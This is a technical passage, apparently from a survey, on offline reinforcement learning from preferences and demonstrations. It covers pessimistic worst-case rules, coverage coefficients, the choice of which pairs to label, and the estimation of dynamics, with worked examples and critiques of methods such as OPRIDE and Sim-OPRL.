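Swapping the minimum and the maximum can also do harm when the learner uses demonstrations as its reference. In the three-answer example at ±0.4, the rewards that leave the least room to improve on the demonstrations give a and b equal weights. Every mixture of a and b is optimal under such a reward, so value-centric pessimism could choose the policy that always answers b, whose true return is 0.5. The expert rule selects the only mixture that does no worse than the demonstrations under every reward in the set.

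Some methods build a confidence set of optimal value functions, which give the best return achievable after each action. Such a set does not determine the return of an arbitrary policy, so researchers use value-centric pessimism. A learner with a set of rewards and known dynamics does not have this problem. For sets of value functions, Liu and colleagues propose a rule that compares the learner's policy with the best policy of each plausible environment. The rule gives less weight to environments whose own best policy exposes a conflict with other members of the confidence set. They bound the loss by the sum of two terms, one for how well the data determine the value function and one for how hard it is to choose a safe policy from the remaining candidates. They also show that choosing a safe policy can remain hard even when the set contains only the true value function and three others.

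### When the worst case is too cautious

The guarantee of never doing worse than the reference can rule out choices that risk a small loss for a large gain. In the table with x and y, let y be the reference. Switching to x would gain 1 in the first environment and lose 0.02 in the second. The reference rule selects y because any positive probability of choosing x makes the worst-case advantage negative.

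The three-answer example has a milder version of the same problem. If every θ in the ±0.4 set were equally likely, b would be better than a in only about 7% of cases. The expert rule copies the demonstrations instead of always answering a, so it gives up 0.13 on average to avoid a loss of at most 0.078. A learner with credible probabilities for the rewards would do better on average by using them.

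Pessimism is also a handicap when good options are rare in the data. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that pessimistic methods avoid poorly covered options even when their true value is high. According to *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025), pessimism does better if the dataset often includes good options, but optimism may do better if it seldom does, since the good options are then among the most uncertain. But a learner can't tell from a fixed dataset whether a rarely seen option is good, so an optimistic learner would also try bad ones. Most existing guarantees assume that the dataset often includes good options.

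Some algorithms have a parameter that sets their level of caution, from ignoring uncertainty to full pessimism. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) analyses such algorithms and describes pessimism as a trade-off in which the learner overestimates returns less but underestimates them more. Reducing the slack ζ similarly lowers caution here, because it leaves fewer rewards to guard against, but the bounds above no longer apply if r* falls outside the set.

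The shape of the set also matters. The ±0.4 set includes the case where θ_1 is at its lowest and θ_2 is at its highest, and only this combination and others near it favour b. A likelihood-based set is closer to an ellipsoid, which excludes many such corners. If the set were a circle around θ*, the learner would always answer a once the radius fell below about 0.35, whereas the square set requires each weight to be known to within ±0.25.

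A more direct remedy is to collect labels that compare a with b, because the choice between them depends only on θ_1 − θ_2. These labels could determine the difference to within ±0.4, which places it between 0.1 and 0.9. The expert rule would then always select a, even if we knew nothing else about the weights except that both are positive.

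## Measuring whether the preference data cover the right comparison

The confidence set limits reward errors on the labelled pairs. The loss of the learned policy depends on a different comparison, between the reference distribution and the comparator policy, and the coverage coefficient measures how much larger the error can be there. Let e = r − r* be the error of a candidate reward r. In the notation used so far, Zhan and colleagues define the coefficient as

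C = max over r in 𝓡 of [ J(μ_ref, e) − J(π̄, e) ] / √( E[ ( e(τ_1) − e(τ_0) )² ] ),

where the denominator averages over pairs with τ_0 from μ0 and τ_1 from μ1, and C is zero if no ratio is positive. The denominator is the root-mean-square error on the labelled pairs. If it is at most 0.1 and C = 3, the learned policy loses at most 0.3 compared with π̄.

C depends on what μ0 and μ1 produce, not on the number of labels. Suppose some wrong reward agrees with r* on the reward difference within every pair that could be labelled, but not on the difference between the reference and π̄. Then C is infinite, and collecting more pairs from the same source does not help.

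### One policy or every policy

In the earlier bandit, labellers compared answer A with answer B 1,000 times and answer C with answer B once. With B as the reference, an error in the reward of A affects nearly every labelled pair, so the coefficient for always answering A is about 1. An error in the reward of C affects only one pair in 1,001, so the coefficient for always answering C is √1001, or about 32. The pessimistic rule's guarantee relative to always answering A depends only on the first coefficient. The best-fit rule's guarantee depends on both, because that rule might choose C by mistake.

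*Pointwise or Pairwise* calls these policy-specific and all-policy coverage. It adds that pessimism is harder to implement because the learner has to know the sampling policy. If r* may lie outside the reward class, the learner also has to know an upper bound on how badly the class fits. One such bound always holds, but it can be much too large when the class is nearly right.

### Whole trajectories or single steps

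Two cruder measures compare probabilities and ignore the reward class. The per-trajectory ratio C_tr is the largest ratio, over all trajectories, of a trajectory's probability under π̄ to its probability under μ0. The per-step ratio C_st is the largest such ratio, over all steps, states and actions, for the probability of being in that state and taking that action at that step. C_st is never larger than C_tr, and Zhan and colleagues show that C ≤ √C_tr when the reference is μ1.

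Suppose a task has 20 steps with two actions available at each, both sampling policies choose each action with probability 1/2, and π̄ always takes the first action. Then C_st is 2, but C_tr is 2^20, about a million, because a random policy has a 1 in 2^20 chance of taking the first action at every step. The bound √C_tr is 1,024.

The coefficient C is about 724 if the reward can be any function of the whole trajectory, but only √10, or about 3.2, if the reward is a sum of one term per step. In the second case, suppose a candidate reward undervalues the first action by δ at every step. The comparator takes that action 10 more times than the reference does on average, so the numerator is 10δ. The number of times two random trajectories take that action has a root-mean-square difference of √10, so the denominator is √10 δ. The ratio is therefore √10, and no other pattern of errors gives a larger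 one.

### What a coefficient of zero means

Jia takes the expert as the reference and the best policy π* as the comparator. If the expert is optimal, the two have the same return under every reward, so the numerator, and therefore C, is always zero. The theorem then gives an optimality gap of zero.

A zero coefficient does not mean that the preference data are good, since the coefficient would be zero even if every labelled pair compared a trajectory with itself. A learner that knows exactly how an optimal expert behaves can copy it without labels. The zero coefficient also does not account for sampling error in the demonstrations. The learner cannot confirm that C is zero without knowing π*, which depends on the unseen reward.

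A small coefficient is more informative when the expert is good but not perfect. The labels are then needed only to resolve the comparisons on which the expert and π* differ.

### From expert data to general data

*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu et al., 2021) studies the same transition for a learner that observes rewards. Its coefficient C* is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often π* visits a pair to how often the dataset contains it. C* equals 1 if the data come from π* and grows as more of the data come from other behaviour.

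For one-step problems with S states, at least two of them, their pessimistic algorithm loses at most of order

√( S(C* − 1) / N ) + S/N,

up to logarithmic factors. With 100 states and 10,000 samples, and ignoring constants, this is 0.01 for C* = 1, about 0.08 for C* = 1.5 and 0.21 for C* = 5. The rate therefore moves from the 1/N of imitation to the 1/√N of general offline learning, and the algorithm does not need to know C*. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no algorithm has a better worst-case rate in this setting.

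With a single state, however, imitation can beat pessimism. If C* is below 2, the best action makes up more than half of the data, so the error from picking the most common action shrinks exponentially with N. For longer decision processes, there is a small gap between the upper and lower bounds when C* is slightly above 1.

Preferences allow a similar interpolation. Suppose μ0, μ1 and the reference are all the same distribution μ. If C_tr is finite, μ is a mixture in which π̄ has a share of p = 1/C_tr. Let D be the difference in average reward error between π̄'s part and the rest. The numerator of C is then (1 − p)D. The mean squared error on independently drawn pairs is twice the variance of e, which is at least p(1 − p)D². Hence

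C ≤ √( (1 − p) / (2p) ) = √( (C_tr − 1) / 2 ).

This is zero when all the data come from π̄, about 0.7 when half do, and about 2.1 when a tenth do.

### Computing the coefficient for linear rewards

For a linear reward r(τ) = θ · φ(τ), let v be the reference's feature expectation minus the comparator's, and let Σ be the average of Δφ Δφᵀ over the labelled pairs, where Δφ is the feature difference within a pair. The root-mean-square error on those pairs is √( (θ − θ*) · Σ(θ − θ*) ). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the error on the comparison v is at most this quantity times

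C_lin = √( v · Σ⁻¹v ).

Given a comparator, the learner can compute C_lin from features alone, before anyone has labelled a single pair.

In the three-answer example, the features are (1, 0) for a, (0, 1) for b and (0, 0) for c, and the demonstrations average (0.74, 0.26). Subtracting the features of always answering a gives v = (−0.26, 0.26). If half of the labelled pairs compare a with c and half compare b with c, Σ is a diagonal matrix with entries 0.5 and 0.5, its inverse has entries 2 and 2, and

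C_lin = √( 2 × 0.26² + 2 × 0.26² ) = 0.52.

If 90% of the pairs compare a with c, the inverse has entries 1.11 and 10, and C_lin rises to 0.87.

If every pair compares a with b, each feature difference is (1, −1) or its negative, and Σ has no inverse. Since v lies along the same direction, we can use the pseudo-inverse, which inverts Σ only in the directions the data cover. The coefficient is then 0.26. The table adds the coefficients for the other two answers, either of which could be the best one for all the learner knows at first:

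| Labelled pairs | Always a | Always b | Always c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a–c, half b–c | 0.52 | 1.48 | 1.11 |
| 90% a–c, 10% b–c | 0.87 | 2.47 | 1.13 |
| All a–b | 0.26 | 0.74 | infinite |
| A third each of a–b, a–c and b–c | 0.37 | 1.05 | 1.27 |

For a fixed bound on the loss, the required number of labels grows with the square of the coefficient. Bounding the loss relative to always answering a therefore takes four times as many labels with the even split between a–c and b–c as with direct comparisons of a with b, and about eleven times as many with the 90/10 split. The infinite entry arises because direct comparisons of a with b give no information about whether c is better than the other two.

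The small multiple of the identity in Jia's Σ makes Σ invertible, so a comparison that the preference data don't cover has a very large coefficient instead of an infinite one.

The same calculation applies to the expert gap. The demonstrated frequencies differ from the expert's true ones by 0.06 each, so v is (−0.06, 0.06) and the even split gives a coefficient of 0.12. Matching this expert takes far fewer labels than matching the best policy.

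### Choosing which pairs to label

Labels are most useful for comparisons that distinguish the reference from a policy that might be best. In the example, once the learner has established that c is poor, it should use its remaining labels to compare a with b. A broad set of comparisons is better while c could still be the best answer.

Many methods aim instead to learn the whole reward. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that many trajectory comparisons are uninformative. Its algorithm collects a batch of unlabelled pairs and picks some to label by D-optimal design, which maximises the determinant of Σ and so shrinks the confidence ellipsoid's volume. In the three-answer example, a D-optimal design gives a third of the labels to each kind of pair. The coefficient for always answering a is then 0.37, compared with 0.26 when every label compares a with b, because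 two thirds of the D-optimal design's labels involve c.

Other designs focus on decisions. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) divides the uncertainty of each comparison by the size of the true difference, to concentrate on comparisons whose outcome is still in doubt. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) selects pairs for language models in advance, using a criterion tied to the performance of the final policy.

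*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) reports that generating more candidate answers per label widens the margin between the compared answers but leaves the comparisons less well connected to each other. It recommends many candidates when labels are scarce and fewer when labels are plentiful. It also advises developers who control the distribution that candidates are drawn from to direct it towards the comparisons that matter most in the application.

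### OPRIDE: ten queries from a recorded dataset

A learner may have a fixed set of recorded trajectories but still be able to choose which pairs people label. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, propose an algorithm for this case. It trains several reward models on resampled versions of the labels collected so far, and a value function V_i for each. It then requests a label for the pair of recorded trajectories that maximises

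| ( V_i(τ_1) − V_j(τ_1) ) − ( V_i(τ_2) − V_j(τ_2) ) |.

The measure is large when two plausible value functions disagree about how much better one trajectory is than the other. Adding a constant to either value function doesn't change the measure, and the same is true of the coverage coefficient. The algorithm retrains the models after each label. Once it has used up its labeling budget, it labels the whole dataset with the average reward model and trains a policy with a standard offline method. As a form of pessimism, it discounts future rewards more heavily where the value estimates disagree most.

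Yang and colleagues tested OPRIDE with ten queries per task, each comparing segments of 50 steps. On ten tasks in Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm problems, they report an average normalised score of 65.3, but their scores for the ten tasks average 67.3. The next best method scored 57.0. On six maze tasks with a simulated four-legged robot, OPRIDE averaged 56.8 against 52.8. This difference is smaller than the ±4.8 spread reported for OPRIDE's average.

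A separate test on seven Meta-World tasks isolates the effect of query choice because every version treated future rewards the same way. The average score was 58 with random queries, 57 with queries on which the reward models disagreed, and 83 with OPRIDE's rule. Choosing queries by reward disagreement alone did no better than choosing them at random, probably because much of the disagreement concerned behaviour that no good policy would show. Most of OPRIDE's advantage came from two tasks, peg insertion and sweeping. On a simple reaching task, all three versions scored between 83 and 88.

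High scores do not always show that the reward model is good. On a pushing task, OPRIDE scored 59.1, but the same offline method scored 57.5 when every reward was zero. On the sweeping task, OPRIDE scored 78.5 and the zero reward gave 29.0, so the labels clearly helped there.

Yang and colleagues bound the loss by an offline-data term, which depends on coverage, and a preference term of order √(κd/K), leaving out logarithms and the discount factor. Here K is the number of queries and d measures the complexity of the class of return differences. The preference term has no coverage coefficient because the analysed learner runs two promising policies and asks for a comparison of the results. But the tested algorithm can choose only among recorded trajectories, so it cannot ask about behaviour missing from the dataset.

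### Why covering every step may not be enough

Zhan and colleagues prove that good per-step coverage does not guarantee learning from trajectory preferences, even if the reward is a sum over steps. Their hard case has one state and two actions, x and y, and only the last two steps matter. With C_st = 2, half of the recorded trajectories take x and then y, and the other half take y and then x. There are two candidate rewards:

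| | x, then y | y, then x | x both times | y both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x earns 1, y earns 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| y earns 1, x earns 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Every recorded trajectory has a total of 1 under both rewards. Each label is therefore equally likely to favor either trajectory, and no number of labels can distinguish the rewards. At each step, what the learner earns on average under the two rewards adds up to 1, so its returns over the two steps add up to 2. The best returns add up to 4, so the learner's losses add up to 2, and it must lose at least 1 under one of the rewards.

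Each action appears half the time at each step, so C_st is only 2. But no trajectory in the dataset contains x twice or y twice, so C_tr and C are both infinite. A learner that saw the reward of each step could identify the true reward from a single trajectory.

Another theorem of Zhan and colleagues concerns the rate. For some processes with per-trajectory ratio at most C_tr, every learner has an expected loss of at least order

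min{ C_tr − 1, √( (C_tr − 1) / N ) }.

In their example for C_tr ≥ 2, the informative trajectory makes up a share 1/C_tr of the data, so only about 2/C_tr of the pairs compare it with anything else. The bound √((C_tr − 1)/2) on the coefficient gives the same dependence on C_tr and N as this example, so in general it cannot be improved by more than logarithmic factors and factors such as κ. However, C_st is as large as C_tr in this example, so the example does not show that a learner's performance gap must grow with C_tr when C_st is much smaller and the reward is additive.

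*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves a related lower bound for any method that uses only pairs sampled from a fixed policy. Such methods include direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. Changing the loss function therefore can't remove the dependence on coverage.

Another option, studied by Zhan and colleagues, is to show the labeller one state and two possible actions, and ask which action would lead to the higher return if the agent acted optimally afterwards. The curvature constant κ then depends on how much one action can change the best achievable return, instead of on the range of total rewards. For a task of 20 steps with rewards up to 1, κ was about 485 million with whole-trajectory comparisons. It falls to about 9.5 if no single action changes the best return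 by more than 2. The labelled states must cover those that π* visits. Of the two policies that sample the actions, one must cover π*'s actions and the other must cover every action. The theorem also requires the best action to be clearly better than the rest in most states. The labeller has to judge what an optimal agent would do next, which may be harder than comparing two finished attempts.

### When trajectory labels are enough

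The hard case depends on the recorded agent taking y at the last step exactly when it took x just before. A Markov policy chooses its action from the current step and state alone, so it can't produce this correlation in a process with one state. If it takes each action half the time at each step, it takes x twice in a quarter of trajectories, which the recorded agent never does.

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) uses this property to transfer reward errors from one policy to another. If a candidate reward's total error is close to zero on most trajectories of a Markov policy, then two beginnings that lead to the same state must have nearly equal errors. This is because they can have the same continuation, which cannot cancel two different errors. The errors at successive steps therefore nearly cancel for other policies too, provided the data cover the states and actions those policies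 use at each step (per-step coverage). The argument's accuracy falls only polynomially with the horizon.

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, turn this idea into guarantees for learned policies. Their trajectories come from one Markov policy, and each has a single noisy label whose average is the total reward. A pessimistic algorithm fits step rewards to these labels and loses at most of order

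H² √( C_st / n ),

up to logarithmic factors, where C_st compares π* with the data policy and n is the number of labelled trajectories. The reward class must contain the true step rewards, and the class of value functions must be able to represent the results of planning under every candidate reward.

The factor H² is unavoidable for such labels. Ren and Xie prove this with a chain that has one state per step, two actions and C_st ≤ 2. A label between 0 and H can have noise of order H, so the learner estimates each step's reward difference with an error of order H/√n. Over H steps, these errors can add up to a loss of order H²/√n. If the learner saw each step's reward with noise of order 1, the loss on this chain would be of order H/√n.

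For general processes, Ren and Xie compare H⁴/ε² trajectories for a loss of ε with a known lower bound of H³/ε² for a learner that sees step rewards. Ignoring constants and coverage, these are 160,000 and 8,000 trajectories when H = 20 and ε = 1.

The guarantee also holds for preferences between two trajectories drawn independently from the data policy. The bound keeps the factor H²√(C_st/n) but adds constants that depend on the Bradley–Terry curve for returns between 0 and H. If these constants grow as κ does, they can matter more than the horizon factor. The matching lower bound applies only to numerical labels.

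These results do not contradict the hard case of Zhan and colleagues, because no single Markov policy can generate that case. A real dataset can still reproduce it by pooling recordings from two Markov policies, one that always takes x and then y and another that always takes y and then x. Low per-step ratios in a pooled dataset are therefore not enough to establish coverage, and one should compute C, or C_lin for linear rewards, on the pairs that people labelled.

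The other requirement is that the objective be a sum of step rewards. Ren and Xie also study tasks in which a trajectory earns 1 if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise. They construct deterministic processes with C_st ≤ 2 in which any offline learner's worst-case expected loss is at least ¼(1 − n · 2^(1−H)). A loss below 1/8 therefore requires more than 2^(H−2) trajectories, which is about 262,000 for H = 20 and 280 trillion for H = 50. The labels carry almost no information because nearly every recorded trajectory fails somewhere, and a label of 0 does not show where. Ren and Xie prove polynomial bounds for some other non-additive objectives, but only when the outcome preserves enough of the differences between step rewards.

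## When the dynamics must also be estimated

To apply a worst-case rule, the learner must compute the return J(π, r) of policies that nobody has run. In text generation, the learner knows the dynamics exactly, so it can sample texts from any policy and score them under every plausible reward. In robotics or medicine, the next state depends on friction, wear or a patient's body, and a fixed dataset shows only what followed the actions someone took.

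*Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* includes experiments on a simulator of sepsis patients, which illustrates the scale of the estimation problem. The simulator has 1,440 states and three treatments that can each be on or off, so there are eight actions and 11,520 state-action pairs. Starting antibiotics returns a high heart rate to normal with probability 0.5. A hospital would have to estimate such probabilities from its records.

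### The worst case over rewards and dynamics

Let P* be the true dynamics, and let J_P(π, r) be the return of π when the next states follow P. The learner can build a confidence set 𝒫_ζ for P* from a class 𝒫 of transition models and the recorded transitions, in the same way as for r*. If 𝒫 is finite and contains P*, a slack of log(|𝒫|/δ) again keeps P* in the set with probability at least 1 − δ. The steps of a trajectory depend on each other, but the proof still works because each factor of the likelihood ratio has expectation 1 given the earlier steps.

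The expert rule then becomes

π̂ = argmax over π of min over P in 𝒫_ζ and r in 𝓡_ζ of [ J_P(π, r) − Ĵ_E(r) ].

The expert's estimated return Ĵ_E(r) needs no model, since it is an average over real trajectories.

If both sets contain the truth, the comparator argument for known dynamics still applies. The true advantage of π̂ over the demonstrations is at least the worst-case advantage of any π̄ in Π. Let P′ and r′ be the model and reward that are worst for π̄. Adding and subtracting J_P*(π̄, r′) gives

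J_P*(π̄, r*) − J_P*(π̂, r*) ≤ [ Ĵ_E(r′ − r*) − J_P*(π̄, r′ − r*) ] + [ J_P*(π̄, r′) − J_P′(π̄, r′) ].

The first bracket is no larger than the bound for known dynamics. The second is new and depends only on a plausible model's error in predicting the comparator's return. Errors in predicting the learned policy's return do not appear in the bound, as was also the case when only the reward was uncertain.

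To bound the new term, we can replace P′ with P* one step at a time. Each replacement changes where the agent goes next, and so changes the rest of its total reward by at most R, the range of a trajectory's total. Hence

J_P*(π̄, r′) − J_P′(π̄, r′) ≤ R Σ_h E[ TV_h ], with the trajectory drawn by running π̄ under P*.

Here TV_h is half the sum of the absolute differences between the next-state probabilities of P* and P′ at step h. With R = 1, H = 20 and an average TV_h of 0.01, the dynamics add at most 0.2 to the gap.

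### Why the expert is an easier comparator

The model has to be accurate only where the comparator goes, and demonstrations come from the states and actions that the expert visits. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* measures how well the data cover the comparator's path with a transition coefficient C_T, the largest ratio, over the models in 𝒫, of the average error on that path to the root-mean-square error on the recorded transitions. When the comparator is the expert, C_T is at most 1 if all the recorded transitions are demonstrations, and at most 1/√p if demonstrations make up a share p of them. For example, it is at most 2 when a quarter of the transitions come from the expert.

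The transition term can stay large when the comparator is better than the expert. Suppose every recorded patient received treatment A and 70% survived, while treatment B, which nobody tried, would save 90%. A flexible class 𝒫 contains a model in which B is always fatal, and no number of these records can rule it out. For a comparator that always gives B, the transition term is 0.9. The learner gives A, which matches the expert and leaves an optimality gap of 0.2.

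Preference data can help here because the label on each pair gives information about the reward, and the two trajectories show how the environment responds. If some of the labelled trajectories include treatment B, they show its effects even when the labels are noisy. Zhan and colleagues' theorem for unknown dynamics covers a learner that estimates both the reward and the transitions from the labelled pairs.

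### Fitting a reward inside an estimated world

*When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses demonstrations and recorded transitions but no preferences. Its method first fits a transition model P̂ and a penalty U(s, a), which lowers the reward where the model is uncertain. In practice the penalty comes from an ensemble of models trained separately on the same task. The method then searches for reward parameters θ whose optimal policy, under P̂ and the penalty, makes the expert's actions most likely.

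The policy also earns a bonus for randomness, which gives it a closed form:

log π_θ(a | s) = Q_θ(s, a) − V_θ(s), where Q_θ(s, a) = r_θ(s, a) + U(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P̂(s′ | s, a) V_θ(s′).

V_θ(s) is the best achievable value from state s in the estimated world. If one adds up log π_θ along an expert trajectory, with discounting, the values of successive states would cancel on average if the next states followed P̂. But the expert acted in the real world, so an error remains. With d_E for the expert's discounted state-action frequencies, the expected log-likelihood is

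L(θ) = L̂(θ) + γ/(1 − γ) · E over d_E of [ Σ_s′ V_θ(s′) ( P̂(s′ | s, a) − P*(s′ | s, a) ) ].

The surrogate L̂(θ) is the expert's penalised return under r_θ minus the best value achievable in the estimated world model. Maximising it therefore selects a reward under which the expert is as close to optimal as possible, a criterion similar to the one that defines the feasible reward set. The remaining term involves model errors only at state-action pairs the expert visits.

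Zeng and colleagues turn this into a sample requirement. Let Ω be the set of pairs the expert visits and S_E the set of states it visits. If each pair in Ω appears often enough, a total of order

|Ω| |S_E| log(|Ω|/δ) / ( (1 − γ)² ε² )

transitions guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the reward maximising L̂ comes within ε of the highest possible L. The constant also contains the square of a bound on V_θ, which can itself grow like 1/(1 − γ). The transitions need not cover the whole state space, but the rarest pair in Ω needs as many records as the commonest.

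This is a guarantee about likelihood, not about return. The best θ is also the best only among policies that are optimal in the penalised, estimated world, and none of these need resemble the expert. If one of them equals the expert's policy, the likelihood gap measures how far the learned policy is from the expert, and Pinsker's inequality converts it into

expert gap ≤ √( (1 − γ) ε / 2 ) / (1 − γ)²

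for rewards between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, where returns can reach 100, keeping the expert gap below 10 requires ε = 0.0002. The required number of transitions grows like 1/ε², so the theorem gives no useful return bound for a dataset of ordinary size. In simulated robot tasks, Zeng and colleagues report better results than earlier offline methods for learning rewards or imitating experts, especially with few demonstrations.

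### Learning the dynamics from non-expert recordings

Recordings of mediocre behaviour are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, and they can still be used to learn how the environment works. Park and Yang (2022), in *Model-based Offline Imitation Learning with Non-expert Data*, fit a transition model to such recordings. They then choose the policy whose simulated behaviour is hardest to tell apart from M recorded expert state-action pairs. An opponent picks the test function f, with values between −1 and 1, on which the simulated and expert behaviour differ most. This is the feature-matching game with test functions in place of features.

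Let ε_T be the model's average error on the non-expert data, now measured by the full sum of absolute differences in next-state probabilities. Let C be the largest factor by which any policy in Π could visit a state-action pair more often than those data do. For rewards of at most 1 per step, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ

expert gap ≤ 2ε_s/(1 − γ) + 2Cε_T/(1 − γ)²,

where ε_s is of order √(log(|F|/δ)/M) and |F| is the number of test functions. Their bound for behaviour cloning multiplies the error in the expert's actions by 1/(1 − γ)². Here the error from limited expert data has only one factor of 1/(1 − γ), and the squared factor has moved to the model error, which cheap data can reduce.

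Park and Yang also treat a case in which the non-expert data include numerical rewards. The learner fits a reward function with average error ε_r and plans in the estimated model. Its loss is at most

2Cε_T/(1 − γ)² + 2Cε_r/(1 − γ).

A reward error affects one step, but a wrong transition can change every step that follows. With γ = 0.99, the factors are 20,000 for the dynamics and 200 for the reward. If C = 1, an error of 0.001 in the dynamics adds 20 to the bound and the same error in the reward adds 0.2, where the largest possible return is 100. At C = 10, the dynamics term is 200, which exceeds the largest possible return and makes the bound useless. The reward term does not apply directly to rewards learned from preferences, because labels on whole trajectories do not necessarily limit the average error at each step.

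C has to cover every policy in Π because the analysed learner treats its model as correct for whichever policy it picks. With the worst-case rule, C only has to cover the comparator. The step-by-step replacement argument also gives a smaller factor, γ/(2(1 − γ)²), which is 4,950 at γ = 0.99. If the comparator is the expert whose transitions supply the data, a model error of 0.001 throughout the confidence set adds about 5 to the bound instead of 20.

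When C is infinite, Park and Yang replace it with two terms, one for the extra model error on the learner's paths and one for the extra model error on the expert's. The dataset fixes the expert's term, but the learner can reduce its own by avoiding states where an ensemble's predictions are uncertain. The algorithm they test does this and also adds a behaviour-cloning loss.

They tested it on three simulated walking and running tasks. The non-expert data came either from a policy that was still learning and reached about half the expert's return, or from a random policy. The scores below are for three expert trajectories, with 0 for random behaviour and 1 for the expert:

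| | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 0.14 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Model from the three demonstrations only | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Model with random data added | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.78 |
| Model with the learning policy's data added | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| True simulator in place of a model | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.82 |

According to the abstract, the method always beats cloning when expert data are scarce. That holds with the learning policy's data, but with random data the method scored worse than cloning on HalfCheetah. The model-based scores are averages of only three runs, so small differences mean little. With 30 expert trajectories, cloning scored between 0.83 and 0.92, and most of the method's advantage disappeared.

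The simulations lasted ten steps and started from states in the non-expert data. When Park and Yang started them from the task's initial states instead, the three scores fell to 0.21, 0.32 and 0.18. The theory assumes complete simulations from the initial states, so it doesn't explain why the practical version works.

### Labelling simulated trajectories

An estimated model can also generate trajectories for people to compare. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* proposes an algorithm called Sim-OPRL for a learner that has unlabelled recordings and can request labels but cannot act in the environment. For each label, it does the following:

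1. For every plausible reward, it finds the best policy in a pessimistic version of the estimated model.
2. Among these policies, it picks the two whose simulated trajectories the plausible rewards disagree about most.
3. It simulates one trajectory from each and asks which is better.

The algorithm is optimistic about rewards so that it explores policies that might be best, and pessimistic about dynamics so that it doesn't waste labels on badly simulated behaviour.

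With N_o recorded transitions and N labels, the paper bounds the optimality gap by

H R C_T √( c log(H𝒩_P/δ) / N_o ) + 2κ α C_R √( c′ log(𝒩_R/δ) / N )

when the labelled pairs come from the recordings. Here 𝒩_P and 𝒩_R are the bracketing numbers of the two model classes, and c and c′ are constants. C_R is a coverage coefficient for preferences, and α is 1 for random pairs and at most 1 for the pairs whose labels are most uncertain. For simulated pairs, the theorem has the same transition term but drops αC_R.

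Simulation can remove this factor because it recombines pieces of recorded trajectories. In Zhan and colleagues' hard case, every recorded trajectory takes x then y, or y then x, and has the same total under both candidate rewards. A model learned from these trajectories can simulate one that takes x twice and another that takes y twice, and preference labels comparing the two would reveal which reward is the true one.

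The proof has two weaknesses, though. It uses a single pessimistic model, and it assumes that this model underestimates the learned policy's return. But the main text defines the model as the one in which the best achievable return is lowest, so it can overestimate a particular policy's return. In the earlier example with actions x and y, this model predicts 0.51 for y, although y might earn 0. Taking the worst case separately for each policy repairs the argument for recorded pairs. Simulation needs one model for all policies, so the practical algorithm instead subtracts an uncertainty penalty, which gives a valid lower bound if the penalty is large enough.

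The other weakness is in the reward term. The confidence set bounds the average error of each plausible reward, but the proof requires a bound on the average, over pairs, of the largest disagreement between plausible rewards. Suppose there are 100 equally common pairs and 100 candidate rewards, each wrong by 0.2 in preference probability on a different pair and correct on the rest. Each candidate has a root-mean-square error of only 0.02, but the largest disagreement is 0.2 on every pair. For linear rewards with d features, using the first bound in place of the second can understate the disagreement by a factor of √d.

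The experiments counted how many labels each method needed to come within 20 points of the best policy on a 0-to-100 return scale. The online method could run its policies in the real environment.

| | Random recorded pairs | Most uncertain recorded pairs | Simulated pairs | Online method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small star-shaped process | 32 | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Grid | 105 | 66 | 49 | 32 |
| Maze of four rooms | 92 | 53 | 41 | 25 |
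| Running robot, random data | 108 | 71 | 50 | 36 |
| Sepsis simulator | not reached | 642 | 225 | 75 |

Simulated trajectories help most in the star-shaped process, where every recorded trajectory passes through the same bad state. That state's penalty mostly cancels when two recordings are compared, but a simulated trajectory can avoid the state. The difference is smaller on the running robot, at 71 labels versus 50. The true reward function supplied all the labels, so the tests do not show whether clinicians could judge simulated patients reliably. A practical advantage of synthetic records is that a hospital need not show labellers real ones.

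More labels cannot make up for a poor dynamics model. If errors in the dynamics alone lower the return by ε_T, the number of labels needed to guarantee a gap of ε grows like 1/(ε − ε_T)². For a target gap of 20, raising ε_T from 10 to 15 multiplies the number of labels by four, and at 20 no number is enough. Better offline data helped in the running robot experiment, which needed 50 simulated comparisons with random data but only 30 with a mixture of medium and expert data. In the star-shaped process, however, a dataset of only optimal behaviour worked badly, because every trajectory was the same and the learner saw nothing about the alternatives.

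### When the two errors cancel

The final loss can be smaller than ε_T, the loss from the dynamics, as the paper's one-step example of cancelling errors shows. Action a_0 leads to a good state worth 1 with probability 0.8, and action a_1 with probability 0.4; the other state is worth 0. The plausible probabilities run from 0.1 to 0.9 for a_0 and from 0.4 to 0.6 for a_1. A pessimistic learner that knows the reward compares the worst cases of 0.1 and 0.4 and picks a_1. If each state's reward could be anything between 0 and 1, both actions have a worst case of 0, so the learner may pick a_0 and lose nothing.

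This version relies on breaking a tie the right way, because the range for a_1 lies inside the range for a_0 and so pessimism can never strictly favour a_0. To remove the tie, let the ranges be 0.3 to 0.9 for a_0 and 0.4 to 1 for a_1, and let the only rival reward swap the values of the two states. A learner that knows the true reward still picks a_1. A learner that must consider both rewards has a worst case of 0.1 for a_0 and 0 for a_1, so it picks a_0. The paper's conclusion is therefore right, though a learner can't rely on being this lucky.

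### BRIDGE: a confidence set of policies

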